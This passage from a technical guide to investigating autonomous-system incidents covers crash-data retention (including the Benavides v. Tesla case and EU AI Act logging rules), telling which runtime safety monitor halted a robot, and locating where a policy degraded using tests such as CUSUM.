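4. When enough of this group have signed, for example three out of five, one of them creates a block and sends it to the motor vehicle department for permanent storage.

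The witnesses' data is the most valuable part of the design. In the paper's example, a vehicle in the crash reports a speed of 20 miles per hour while its neighbours report a higher one. Police could use the disagreement to look for a faulty speed sensor, which they would miss with only the vehicle's own log.

The signatures add much less, because they show only that the data arrived unchanged. A vehicle that reports a false speed also computes the hash of its report, so the two match and the vehicles that check the report have no reason to refuse it. The design also needs other vehicles nearby. Without them there is no block, and investigators have to rely on the ordinary crash recorder. Guo and colleagues had not yet tested the scheme when they published it.

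A ledger of this kind would not suit most rejected actions, since a successful rejection prevents the crash that starts the process. Nearby vehicles also have no access to what the policy proposed. Because the motor vehicle department keeps the permanent record, participants still have to trust a central body. The vehicles could send signed hashes to the department instead, which would give similar protection against later edits without broadcasting every witness's location. A ledger makes more sense where several companies need a shared record and will not accept any single body to keep it.

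### Benavides v. Tesla

An intact record is little help to an injured person who cannot get it from the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

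*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how Tesla normally collects crash data. The car's computer packs the data into a single file, called a snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system then unpacks the file, spreads its contents across several servers and indexes them by Autopilot computer ID and trip ID. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video of what the car detected and what it planned to do.

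When the plaintiffs asked for these data in May 2023, Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs but not the snapshot, which had been on its servers since the crash. It searched for the snapshot under both identifiers and wrongly concluded that the car had never sent it.

The car's own copy was also nearly lost. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt shortly after the crash, and the car then automatically marked its copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and media unit to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

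In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered both units from the police. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs objected. Switching it on risked starting a software update on the storage that held the snapshot. He worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the storage, and within minutes found the snapshot and the server's confirmation that it had received the file. The confirmation served the same purpose as an outside anchor because it was evidence, held outside Tesla's servers, that the company had received a record it could not find.

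The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy them. Thadani and Siddiqui report an Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In April 2025 the District Court found negligence but not enough evidence of deliberate withholding. It refused to enter judgment against Tesla but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data.

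At trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At a steady 62 miles per hour, those distances are roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs argued that it showed the system had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. In their request for sanctions, they had also claimed that separate log data would show the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet, or about 3.8 seconds, away.

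In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict does not show how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial, and the judge refused the request in February 2026.

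Tesla then appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

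The case shows how much can depend on one company's search of its own index, though not that manufacturers usually fail to produce such data. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman says that plaintiffs in Tesla cases very often obtain a spreadsheet of operating data from the company's servers. A manufacturer could reduce the dependence on its own search by giving the owner a receipt with the snapshot's hash and keeping the car's copy until an investigator releases it. The car's copy may become harder to reach without the manufacturer's help. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

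### The EU AI Act and retention

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The recorded events must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, the companies that supply the systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them, to keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

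These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to high-risk systems that form part of a product from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The three articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves largely to their own safety legislation.

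The legal minimum of six months is short for an investigation. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, and the request for the snapshot came two years after that. An operator that deleted everything at six months would have had nothing left to search. Operators would do better to keep routine logs for a short time and hold the data from any injury or serious rejection until the investigation and any lawsuit are over.

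For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which fields to log, the sampling rate or how much time before and after an event the log should cover, and it doesn't explicitly require a record of rejected actions. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither of the two main ones was finished. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage of consultation. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what to tell users about the logs. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values, from changes in its users or surroundings. Once the EU formally adopts the European standard, companies that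 follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

Long retention conflicts with privacy. The delivery robot films people who have not agreed to it, and European data protection law limits how long an operator may keep images that identify them. Veitas and Delaere (2018), in *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, want a vehicle recorder to keep its data confidential, intact and available. Confidentiality can conflict with availability. If only the manufacturer holds the decryption key, the images are hidden from outsiders, including an injured pedestrian's lawyer. An operator could split the key between the manufacturer and an independent body, and log every use of it.

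Deletion can also break a hash chain. If the chain covers the images, nobody can check a record's hash once its image is deleted. The logger can avoid this by putting only each image's hash into the chain and storing the image separately. VeritasChain's framework uses another method, crypto-shredding, in which the operator encrypts the data and later destroys the key. The encrypted file stays in place, so the chain can still be checked, but nobody can view the image.

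### Crash recorders without time or place

European law resolves the conflict between privacy and investigation differently for ordinary crash recorders. The General Safety Regulation requires these recorders in new cars but forbids them to store the time or location of a crash.

The argument for the ban is privacy. Drivers cannot refuse or switch off the recorder, so the regulation requires anonymous data and prohibits any information that could identify the vehicle or its owner. An exact time and place could easily identify them, because anyone could match these details with a news report or a police file. A collection of such records would also reveal where particular people had been, including drivers who had done nothing wrong.

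Safety researchers object that the ban defeats the recorder's purpose. The European Transport Safety Council's *Response to the Public Consultation* (2025) describes the data on their own as "virtually useless" to researchers. Without a location, for example, they cannot look up the speed limit to judge whether the recorded speed was appropriate for the road.

The objection is strongest for research that combines thousands of crashes. Police at the scene of a single crash already know where and when it happened, although an undated record may leave them unsure whether it belongs to that crash or to an earlier bump. Researchers could get much of what they need from fields such as the speed limit, the type of road and whether it was dark, which would identify a driver less readily than an exact time and place.

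The ban does not cover the DSSAD, whose entries carry time stamps, or the delivery robot. An investigator can also use the robot's recorded date, time, location and heading to calculate where the sun was, and check whether it could have been shining into the camera nine seconds before the robot stopped.

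## Finding which monitor responded, and whether it was right

The log of a halted delivery robot may contain several alarms, and the first one to go off is not always the one that stopped the robot. An investigator can sort them out in four steps:

1. List every threshold crossing in order of step number, because the clocks on two computers may disagree.
2. Find the verdict that started the fallback.
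3. Rerun each monitor on its logged inputs and compare the result with the logged verdict.
4. Remove the monitors one at a time and work out whether the system would still have rejected the action.

Suppose engineers have changed the robot's novelty monitor to reject an action only after three high scores in a row, and the robot halts again. The table shows the last four steps.

| Step | Novelty score (threshold 0.90) | Novelty verdict | Distance left after stopping (limit 0.20 m) | Stopping-distance verdict |
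|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.88 | Pass | 0.40 m | Pass |
| −2 | 0.92 | Pass, first high score | 0.33 m | Pass |
| −1 | 0.94 | Pass, second high score | 0.25 m | Pass |
| 0 | 0.95 | Reject | 0.18 m | Reject |

The novelty score crossed its threshold first, at step −2. At step 0 both monitors rejected the action, and the arbitrator, which gives priority to obstacles, acted on the stopping-distance monitor's rejection. An operator would file this halt under obstacles if counting only the arbitrator's entries, but under unfamiliar images if counting first crossings. The investigator should report both, because the arbitrator's entry shows why the robot braked at that moment, and the first crossing is a good place to start looking for a cause.

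An early alarm may also have nothing to do with the halt. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that engineers can spend a long time debugging tempting but unrelated errors in a log. Its method works backwards from the failure, using a contract for each component that states what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. If a component received acceptable inputs and still broke its guarantee, the fault lies there. If its inputs were bad, the search moves to whatever supplied them. For the delivery robot, the search would start at the brakes and work back through the arbitrator and the monitors to the sensors.

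### Rerunning the monitors

Most monitors are small enough to rerun on a laptop. If the rerun gives the logged verdict, the monitor ran as programmed. If it doesn't, the investigator may have the wrong software version or threshold, or the recorder may have saved inputs that differ from those the monitor received. The monitor may also have run too late to use the newest reading.

A rerun can give a different result from the log just because it starts too late. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes Copilot, a tool that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Its introductory example is a thermostat that turns on the heating when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 degrees. The thermostat starts with five placeholder readings of 19.5. If the room has been at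 17 degrees for some time, the original thermostat turns the heating on, but a freshly started copy leaves it off until four real readings have replaced placeholders. Similarly, a rerun of the robot's novelty monitor needs the two scores before the rejection.

The compiled monitor can also differ from its specification. Copilot translates each monitor into a C program, and Scott and colleagues found that the translated function for finding a number's sign returned 1 instead of 0 when given zero. Copilot's developers have fixed the bug. To find an error like this, an investigator should rerun both the program from the vehicle and the original specification. If only the program reproduces the logged verdict, the error is probably in the translation.

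Scott and colleagues built a verifier that proves that a given monitor's program and specification produce equivalent outputs for the same inputs. An investigator who has this proof could skip comparing those outputs. Neither the proof nor a successful rerun shows that the specification describes the right danger.

### Removing one monitor at a time

The delivery robot rejects an action if any monitor rejects it. At step 0, both the stopping-distance monitor and the novelty monitor rejected the action, so removing either one alone would not have changed the result. An investigator who removed only one monitor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the rejection. Also testing the monitors in combination avoids this mistake. The robot accepts the action only when both monitors are removed, so each was sufficient for the rejection and neither was necessary.

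Which monitors were necessary for the rejection depends on the arbitrator's rule. If the robot required two of its three monitors to vote for rejection and exactly two did, removing either vote would have let the action through, so both were necessary. Three monitors have eight possible combinations of votes and ten have 1,024, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

*Causality and Decision-making* (2025) gives a formal version of the test and applies it to a website whose front end shows an error. The analysis changes the state of the user database while holding every other component in the state it had after the failure, and identifies the database fault as the cause. An investigator can do the same with a robot by changing one monitor's verdict and holding the others at their logged values.

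Holding everything else fixed is reasonable within a single step, but less reasonable over several steps. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) discusses an earlier method that corrects the logged behaviour of faulty components and checks whether the violation disappears. Other researchers found a case where this method missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affected another's.

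The same problem arises with the delivery robot. Suppose the novelty monitor had needed four high scores instead of three. Without the stopping-distance monitor, the action at step 0 would have gone through, but the novelty monitor might well have rejected the next one, 50 milliseconds and 7.5 centimetres later. The stopping-distance monitor would then have been necessary for the rejection at step 0 but perhaps not for the halt. The investigator can't determine this from the log alone, because the images from step 0 onwards were taken while the robot was braking. The investigator would have to simulate what the camera would have seen if the robot had kept going.

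### When one response hides another

A backup that works can hide the failure of the system it backs up. On 22 February 1983, the water level in the steam generators at the Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey fell sharply. The automatic protection system correctly sent a signal to shut the reactor down, but both circuit breakers failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, according to NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

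The reactor had shut down, and the plant's staff did not notice that the automatic system had failed. The system failed again on 25 February, and an operator again had to step in. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, says that the company discovered the first failure only on 26 February, after questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when it re-examined a four-day-old computer printout of the sequence of events.

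The automatic system's verdict had been right and on time, but it had no effect because its signal reached only one release mechanism in each breaker, and that mechanism failed. The manual control also operated a second one. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. To catch a failure like this, an investigator has to check whether the verdict credited with the machine's response actually caused it. If the delivery robot's monitor rejects an action and the wheels slow only three seconds later, something else may have slowed them.

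Software can also hide a monitor's failure. Some programs stop checking after the first rejection, so the log has no results from the remaining monitors. A command limiter may also reduce an absurdly high speed before the other monitors examine it, so they approve a command the policy never proposed.

Hobbs and colleagues analysed, on paper, a flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation while a safety filter corrected its commands. The aircraft's own safety trips would switch off the network and the filter together, and a human pilot could take over at any time. If a trip fires, investigators can't tell from the flight alone whether the filter would have prevented the danger a moment later. Developers can preserve more evidence by letting every monitor keep checking the policy's original proposals, without acting on the results, after another safeguard has taken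 control.

### A healthy monitor with a false reading

A monitor can pass every check on its software and still fail to prevent a crash. Suppose the operator buys a larger delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and takes 0.2 seconds to start braking. Its stopping-distance monitor estimates the clear distance from the camera instead of a laser scanner. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, the robot needs

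*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.4 metres.

The monitor calculates a margin by subtracting the distance the robot needs from the clear distance, and rejects an action when the margin is zero or less. In one of the steps before the robot hits a bollard, the log shows a clear distance of 3.0 metres, a margin of +0.6 metres and a pass. Glare had made the gap look 1 metre too long, so the bollard was actually 2.0 metres away. The true margin was −0.4 metres, and the monitor should already have rejected the action.

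Rerunning the monitor would give +0.6 metres again, because its software was working correctly. It did reject an action 0.3 seconds later, when its estimate of the distance had fallen to 2.4 metres, but the bollard was actually 1.4 metres away. The robot travelled 0.4 metres before the brakes acted and hit the bollard at about 1.4 metres per second. With an accurate distance, the monitor would have rejected an action half a second earlier and the robot would have stopped just in time.

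Comparing the camera's distance estimates with the wheel travel would not have exposed the error. Between the pass and the rejection, the estimated gap shrank by 0.6 metres and the wheels covered 0.6 metres, and the two figures would also have matched if the camera's reading had been correct. The comparison can expose some other errors. For example, if the glare had made every distance look 50 per cent too long, the estimated gap would have shrunk by 0.9 metres over the same 0.6 metres of travel.

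Finding a constant error requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the camera. A laser scan would provide one, and so does the collision in this case. The wheels covered 2.0 metres between the logged pass and the impact, so the fixed bollard must have been 2.0 metres away at the time of the pass. After a near miss, someone could measure the gap between the stopped robot and the obstacle, then add the distance the robot had travelled since the pass. This works only if nobody has moved the robot and the obstacle has stayed in place, so it won't work for most pedestrians.

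The investigator should check the other inputs. If the robot had been travelling 0.1 metres per second faster than its speed sensor indicated, it would have needed over 0.2 metres more to stop. Braking 10 per cent weaker than the value the monitor used, perhaps because of wet pavement, would have added about the same distance.

### Correct, needless, late and missing responses

Once the investigator has an independent measurement, the response can be classified.

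| Response | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The proposed action was dangerous and the response came in time | The true state, the proposed action, an estimate of what it would have done, and the result of the fallback |
| Needless | The proposed action was safe | The same true state, proposed action and estimate |
| Late | The response came after the fallback could last have prevented the harm | The time at which the true margin ran out, and the times of the verdict and the braking |
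| Missing | There was danger but no response | A recording that some other trigger started, and an independent measurement of the danger |

The larger robot's rejection was late by half a second. Had its camera missed the bollard completely, the response would have been missing.

Hobbs and colleagues use a similar list in their hazard analysis. They treat a control action as unsafe if the system provides it in the wrong context, fails to provide it, times it badly, or continues it for too long or not long enough. Duration deserves a separate check because a fallback can start correctly but release control too soon. The robot would then drive back towards the obstacle.

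Missing responses are much harder to count than needless ones because a recorder that starts only on rejections never saves them. A monitor could therefore appear overcautious even if its main fault is overlooking hazards. To find the missing responses, investigators need recordings of collisions, random baseline windows or a continuous log.

Investigators also have to decide what the monitor was supposed to do. If the delivery robot stops for an empty plastic bag, the monitor has correctly applied its clear-distance rule, but the stop was unnecessary for safety. Unless investigators decide before counting errors whether to judge the monitor by its rule or by what safety required, they can make the error rate much higher or lower by switching between the two standards.

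### Stopping a robot arm at the alarm

The choice of standard matters in an experiment in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A barrier certificate is a function *B* of the machine's state, used to bound the probability that the machine ever leaves its safe region. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and must not rise in expected value from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability is at most *B*(*x*₀) for a machine that starts in state *x*₀. When a neural network learns *B* from data, the conditions may not hold, especially after the machine or its surroundings change.

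The monitor looks for evidence that *B* is rising when it should not. It starts with a score *M* of 1 and updates it after each step:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 + *λ*ₜ*δ*ₜ₊₁),

where *δ*ₜ₊₁ is the change in *B*, and *λ*ₜ is a weight that the monitor chooses from earlier changes. Repeated rises multiply the score, while an isolated one has little lasting effect. If the certificate is valid, the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* during a run is at most *α*. The guarantee is "anytime-valid", which means that the monitor can check the score at every step without increasing this probability.

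Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a learned policy that follows written instructions. The arm had three tasks, such as opening a drawer, with ten starting positions for each. They introduced six faults, which gave 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. They ran each case with and without a protective stop at the alarm, using the same starting position and random seed. Only the stop differed between the two runs, so this is a direct version of the removal test.

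| Fault (30 runs each) | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without the stop | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| 90° rotation, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 137 | 83 | 19 |

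Stopping at the alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 (46 per cent) to 19 (11 per cent). In one run with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154. Without the stop, the arm left the box at step 206, 2.6 seconds after the alarm.

Some of the remaining runs had no advance alarm because the arm left the box too quickly. This happened most often in the drawer task with a 25-newton push and in bowl tasks with a rotation of 137° or 180°. The arm left within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor could accumulate enough evidence. An investigator who judged the monitor by whether the arm stayed in the box would classify these responses as missing. Cao and colleagues don't count them as monitor failures, because the monitor tests whether the certificate still holds and does not predict where the arm will go.

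Whether a response was needless also depends on the standard. At least 54 of the 137 alarms stopped the arm in runs that would have stayed inside the box anyway, including all 15 with the 10-newton push. But the fault was real in every case, so these alarms may have been right about the certificate. Under the 10-newton push, the arm completed its task in 12 runs without the stop and 10 with it.

The researchers made the monitor quick to respond by starting its threshold at about 3.7 and raising it to 10 by the end of the run. According to their formula, this increases the limit on false alarms from 10 per cent of runs to about 27 per cent, although none of the 30 fault-free runs had one. With a constant threshold of 10, 40 faulty runs were unsafe despite the stop, and with a threshold that started much higher, 65 were.

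The monitor also read 134 values, including the positions of the arm and the objects, directly from the simulator, an advantage few real monitors have. The experiment therefore can't show how the monitor would respond to a false reading like the larger robot's.

### LabGuard and the problem of self-counting

In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) translated written laboratory safety rules into monitors for a simulated robot. For example, to enforce a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, a monitor checks what is already in the container before the robot pours. In 14 tasks with a learned policy, the monitors changed or blocked between 0.07 and 0.42 per cent of the robot's actions. The success rate rose slightly in most tasks and by about 13 percentage points in two that involved heating a liquid, though the results varied widely between runs.

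The low intervention rate shows that the monitors rarely interfered with the policy, but not whether their decisions were correct. Yang and colleagues report between 0.2 and 0.6 safety violations per run, but this count includes only violations that the safety layer detected, so it could fall because a monitor had stopped detecting a hazard. The runs without the safety layer have no comparable count, so these tasks can't show whether the monitors reduced violations.

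A separate test, in which a weak policy poured liquids, does have a comparison. Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run and the success rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent. Yang and colleagues describe the scoring as independent of the safety layer, but according to their appendix, the scorer replayed every run through the same kind of compiled monitor. The comparison is fair in that both sets of runs were scored the same way, but if a rule was wrong, the scorer would have repeated the mistake. An independent score would need to use the simulator's own record of what spilled, mixed or collided.

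The pouring test also shows how much the monitors overlap. Yang and colleagues tried each of the four parts of the safety layer alone, and the parts reduced violations by 0.3, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9 per run. These reductions add up to 4.2, but the complete system reduced violations by only 2.2, so several parts must have been preventing the same violations. To find out which parts the system doesn't need, the researchers would have to remove them from the complete system one at a time.

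In another test, Yang and colleagues decided in advance which of 100 scripted scenarios were unsafe, so they could count the ones the monitors missed. Of the 70 unsafe scenarios, LabGuard caught 41. With perfectly translated rules it would have caught 54, so 13 of the misses came from translation errors. No version caught the other 16 because the system had no monitor for the hazard, such as a reaction that gives off heat. Rerunning the existing monitors on logged data would never reveal this gap, since each would correctly report no violation of its rule.

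## Finding where the policy degraded

Knowing which monitor stopped the delivery robot doesn't explain why the policy had steered it into trouble, so an investigator still has to work out when the robot's behaviour became abnormal and whether the fault lay in a sensor, the perception software, the policy, an actuator or the surroundings. Timing alone doesn't identify the source of the fault. For example, glare may have reached the camera nine seconds before the halt, while the policy kept steering well until a loose wheel began to drag four seconds before the halt.

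A policy's weights do not usually change while a robot drives, so a policy that "degraded" is the same network as before unless someone has installed an update. It may have started to receive inputs it handles badly, its memory may have carried over an earlier error, or other software may have converted its output incorrectly.

### The cumulative-sum test

One odd value proves little, because ordinary driving produces odd values too. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small departures until chance becomes a poor explanation for them. The investigator picks a quantity that should stay steady, such as the novelty score or the change in steering command from one step to the next. If the policy plans several steps ahead, the disagreement between successive plans for the same moment is another candidate. Baseline windows supply the quantity's normal mean and standard deviation, and the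 investigator converts each logged value into *x*(*t*), the number of standard deviations above the mean. The test then computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k),

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when S exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero during normal driving, and *h* sets how much evidence the test needs. A second sum with −*x*(*t*) in place of *x*(*t*) catches falls as well as rises.

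Suppose *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5, and the mean of *x* shifts from 0 to 1. S then grows by 0.5 per step on average and passes 5 after about 10 steps, or half a second at 20 steps per second. A shift of two standard deviations takes about four steps. A lasting shift smaller than 0.5 triggers the alarm only when random variation adds to it.

These settings also produce many false alarms. If the values are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation puts the average time to a false alarm at about 940 steps, or 47 seconds. Raising *h* to 10 extends that to about two hours and doubles the delay to roughly 20 steps. The extra half-second is acceptable for an investigator but may be too long for a monitor. In some of Cao and colleagues' tests, the robot arm left its workspace before their monitor had gathered enough evidence to stop it. Camera images taken 50 milliseconds apart are very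 similar, so their scores are not independent, and false alarms will be more frequent than the approximation predicts. Running the test on baseline windows and counting the alarms is safer than relying on the approximation.

### Dating the onset

The alarm always comes after the onset, so the investigator estimates the onset by working backwards from the alarm to the last step at which S was zero and taking the step after it. The table gives an example with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

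| Step | x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 5.4 (alarm) |

S was last zero at step 3, so the best estimate of the onset is step 4, 0.4 seconds before the alarm. If the shift was one standard deviation and the noise is normal, these values would be half as probable with an onset at step 2 or step 6 as with one at step 4. That is not enough to rule either out, so the investigator should report a range. If the context window opens after the onset, S starts climbing almost at once and the estimate will be near the first recorded step.

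A gradual drift has no sharp onset. Suppose dirt builds up on the robot's lens and the mean of *x* rises by 0.01 a step. Ignoring noise, S stays at zero until the mean passes 0.5 at step 50, and the alarm comes at about step 82. Working backwards from the alarm puts the onset at about step 50, 2.5 seconds after the dirt began to build up. With *k* = 0.25, the estimate would be about step 25. Nothing happened to the lens at either step, and the estimate depends on the investigator's choice of *k*. For a drift, it is more honest to report the last period that matched normal driving and the first that clearly did not. Fitting a line through the rising values can give an earlier starting point, but only if the dirt built up at a constant rate.

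### Testing each part against the log

The investigator can run the test on the signals that pass between the parts and see which became abnormal first. This works best when the parts fail slowly. A fault can spread quickly because the robot's movements determine what its camera sees next. If a wheel drags, for example, the robot turns, the image shifts, and the policy changes its command to compensate. Within a few steps every signal looks abnormal, and the error in estimating when each one changed may be larger than the time the fault took to spread.

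Substituting a corrected input separates the parts more reliably. The investigator gives one part the input it should have received and checks whether its output returns to normal. The table lists a comparison and a substitution for each part. Some policies, including the delivery robot's, handle perception and steering in one network, so for them the second and third rows count as one.

| Part | Comparison with normal operation | Substitution |
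|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Brightness, sharpness and blocked areas of the image; agreement with a second sensor | Give the perception software a clean image of the same place |
| Perception | Its estimates against an independent measurement | Give the policy the correct estimate |
| Policy | Its proposals against those it made on similar inputs | Give the same inputs to a trusted controller |
| Actuator | The measured response against the executed action, allowing for the usual lag | Send the logged commands to a robot in good repair |
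| Surroundings | Light, surface and crowding against the range in the baseline windows | Send a robot in good repair to the same place in the same conditions |

When the delivery robot halted, its policy was proposing a left turn of 35 degrees per second. An investigator could replace the glare image with a baseline image from the same spot, without changing the laser scan or speed. If the proposed turn falls to 2 degrees per second, the glare image caused it. If it stays near 35, the investigator should examine the laser scan, the policy's memory and the policy itself.

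If the policy has a memory, the investigator has to replace all 180 images since the glare began and let the network rebuild its hidden state, which otherwise still carries the effect of nine seconds of glare. The baseline image may also differ in other ways, such as including a parked bicycle, and an image with the glare edited out may be unlike those the network was trained on. As a control, the investigator can make the same kind of substitution at a step from normal driving, where the proposal should hardly change.

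If substituting a clean image restores normal steering, the camera may have been faulty, or it may have been working properly in difficult light. Engineers can often tell which from the log, because a smear on the lens stays on the same pixels when the robot turns, while the sun moves across the image.

### Aircraft on a runway centreline

Researchers have studied a changed environment in detail using aircraft that steer themselves along a runway. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann analysed a simulated runway system like the one in He and colleagues' tests. The system's neural network estimates only the distance from the centreline and the heading error, and a separate, simple controller turns these estimates into steering.

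The network's training data was all collected at 9 a.m. The system performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, which was absent from the training data, and the system effectively stopped working. The camera, network and controller stayed the same all day. An investigator with only the steering commands would see the aircraft wander off the line, but would need the images and the time of day to find out why. The remedy from He and Schumann is a rule that allows the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., although they report that performance is already falling in the last half-hour.

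The study also shows why an error in one component does not establish that the component caused the failure. He and Schumann compared two networks by checking their estimates against the aircraft's true position. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both kept the aircraft on course well enough because the controller tolerated the errors. The network that performed better overall failed when dirt on the lens covered certain parts of the image, while the weaker network was less sensitive to the dirt's position. An investigator who finds a smear therefore also needs to know its position in the image and the version of the network.

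The monitoring rules from He and Schumann can serve as a checklist for locating a fault. Some test the camera image for brightness, blur or a blocked area. Others test whether the network's estimates freeze or jump, whether the aircraft is weaving, and whether the runway and time of day are permitted. If the image rules fail well before the network rules, the search should begin with the lens or the lighting. The system reads these signals only once a second, so a cumulative-sum test with the settings above would take about ten seconds to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

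Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes similar tests at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment company. Engineers deliberately trained networks badly, then tested one trained only on morning images at 4 p.m. and one trained only on afternoon images at noon. In both tests, monitors slowed or halted the aircraft to keep it safe. The slides show that this arrangement can work, but not how often, because they give no failure rates or warning times.

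The Collins design is more useful to an investigator because three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in different ways. One uses satellite-navigation speeds, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third uses acceleration measurements. If the network puts the aircraft 1 metre from the line and all three monitors put it at 4 metres, the network is probably wrong. But the monitors are not fully independent, because the image-processing monitor can reset the satellite monitor's position, and either of them can provide the starting point for the acceleration monitor. If glare or a shadow causes an image-processing error just before a reset, the error can spread to all three monitors, so the log should record every reset.

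In both projects, the researchers knew what time of day the training images were taken, which made the cause easier to identify. After a real incident, investigators can't be sure that time of day is the right variable to check, and the network's training may have gaps that its developers never noticed.

### Finding the failed step in an agent's log

A language-model agent's log is mostly text, so investigators look for a particular step instead of a shift in a number. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find that step. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

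A decisive error can come later than the onset, the step where the agent's behaviour first went wrong. If an agent misreads a web page at step 4, corrects itself at step 6 and makes a fatal mistake at step 20, the onset is step 4 and the decisive error is step 20.

The benchmark's correct answers are partly a matter of judgement. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels before discussing them. The definition also assumes that the agents would have acted correctly after the corrected step, but real agents may not. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against using a single label and proposes a benchmark that allows several defensible attributions.

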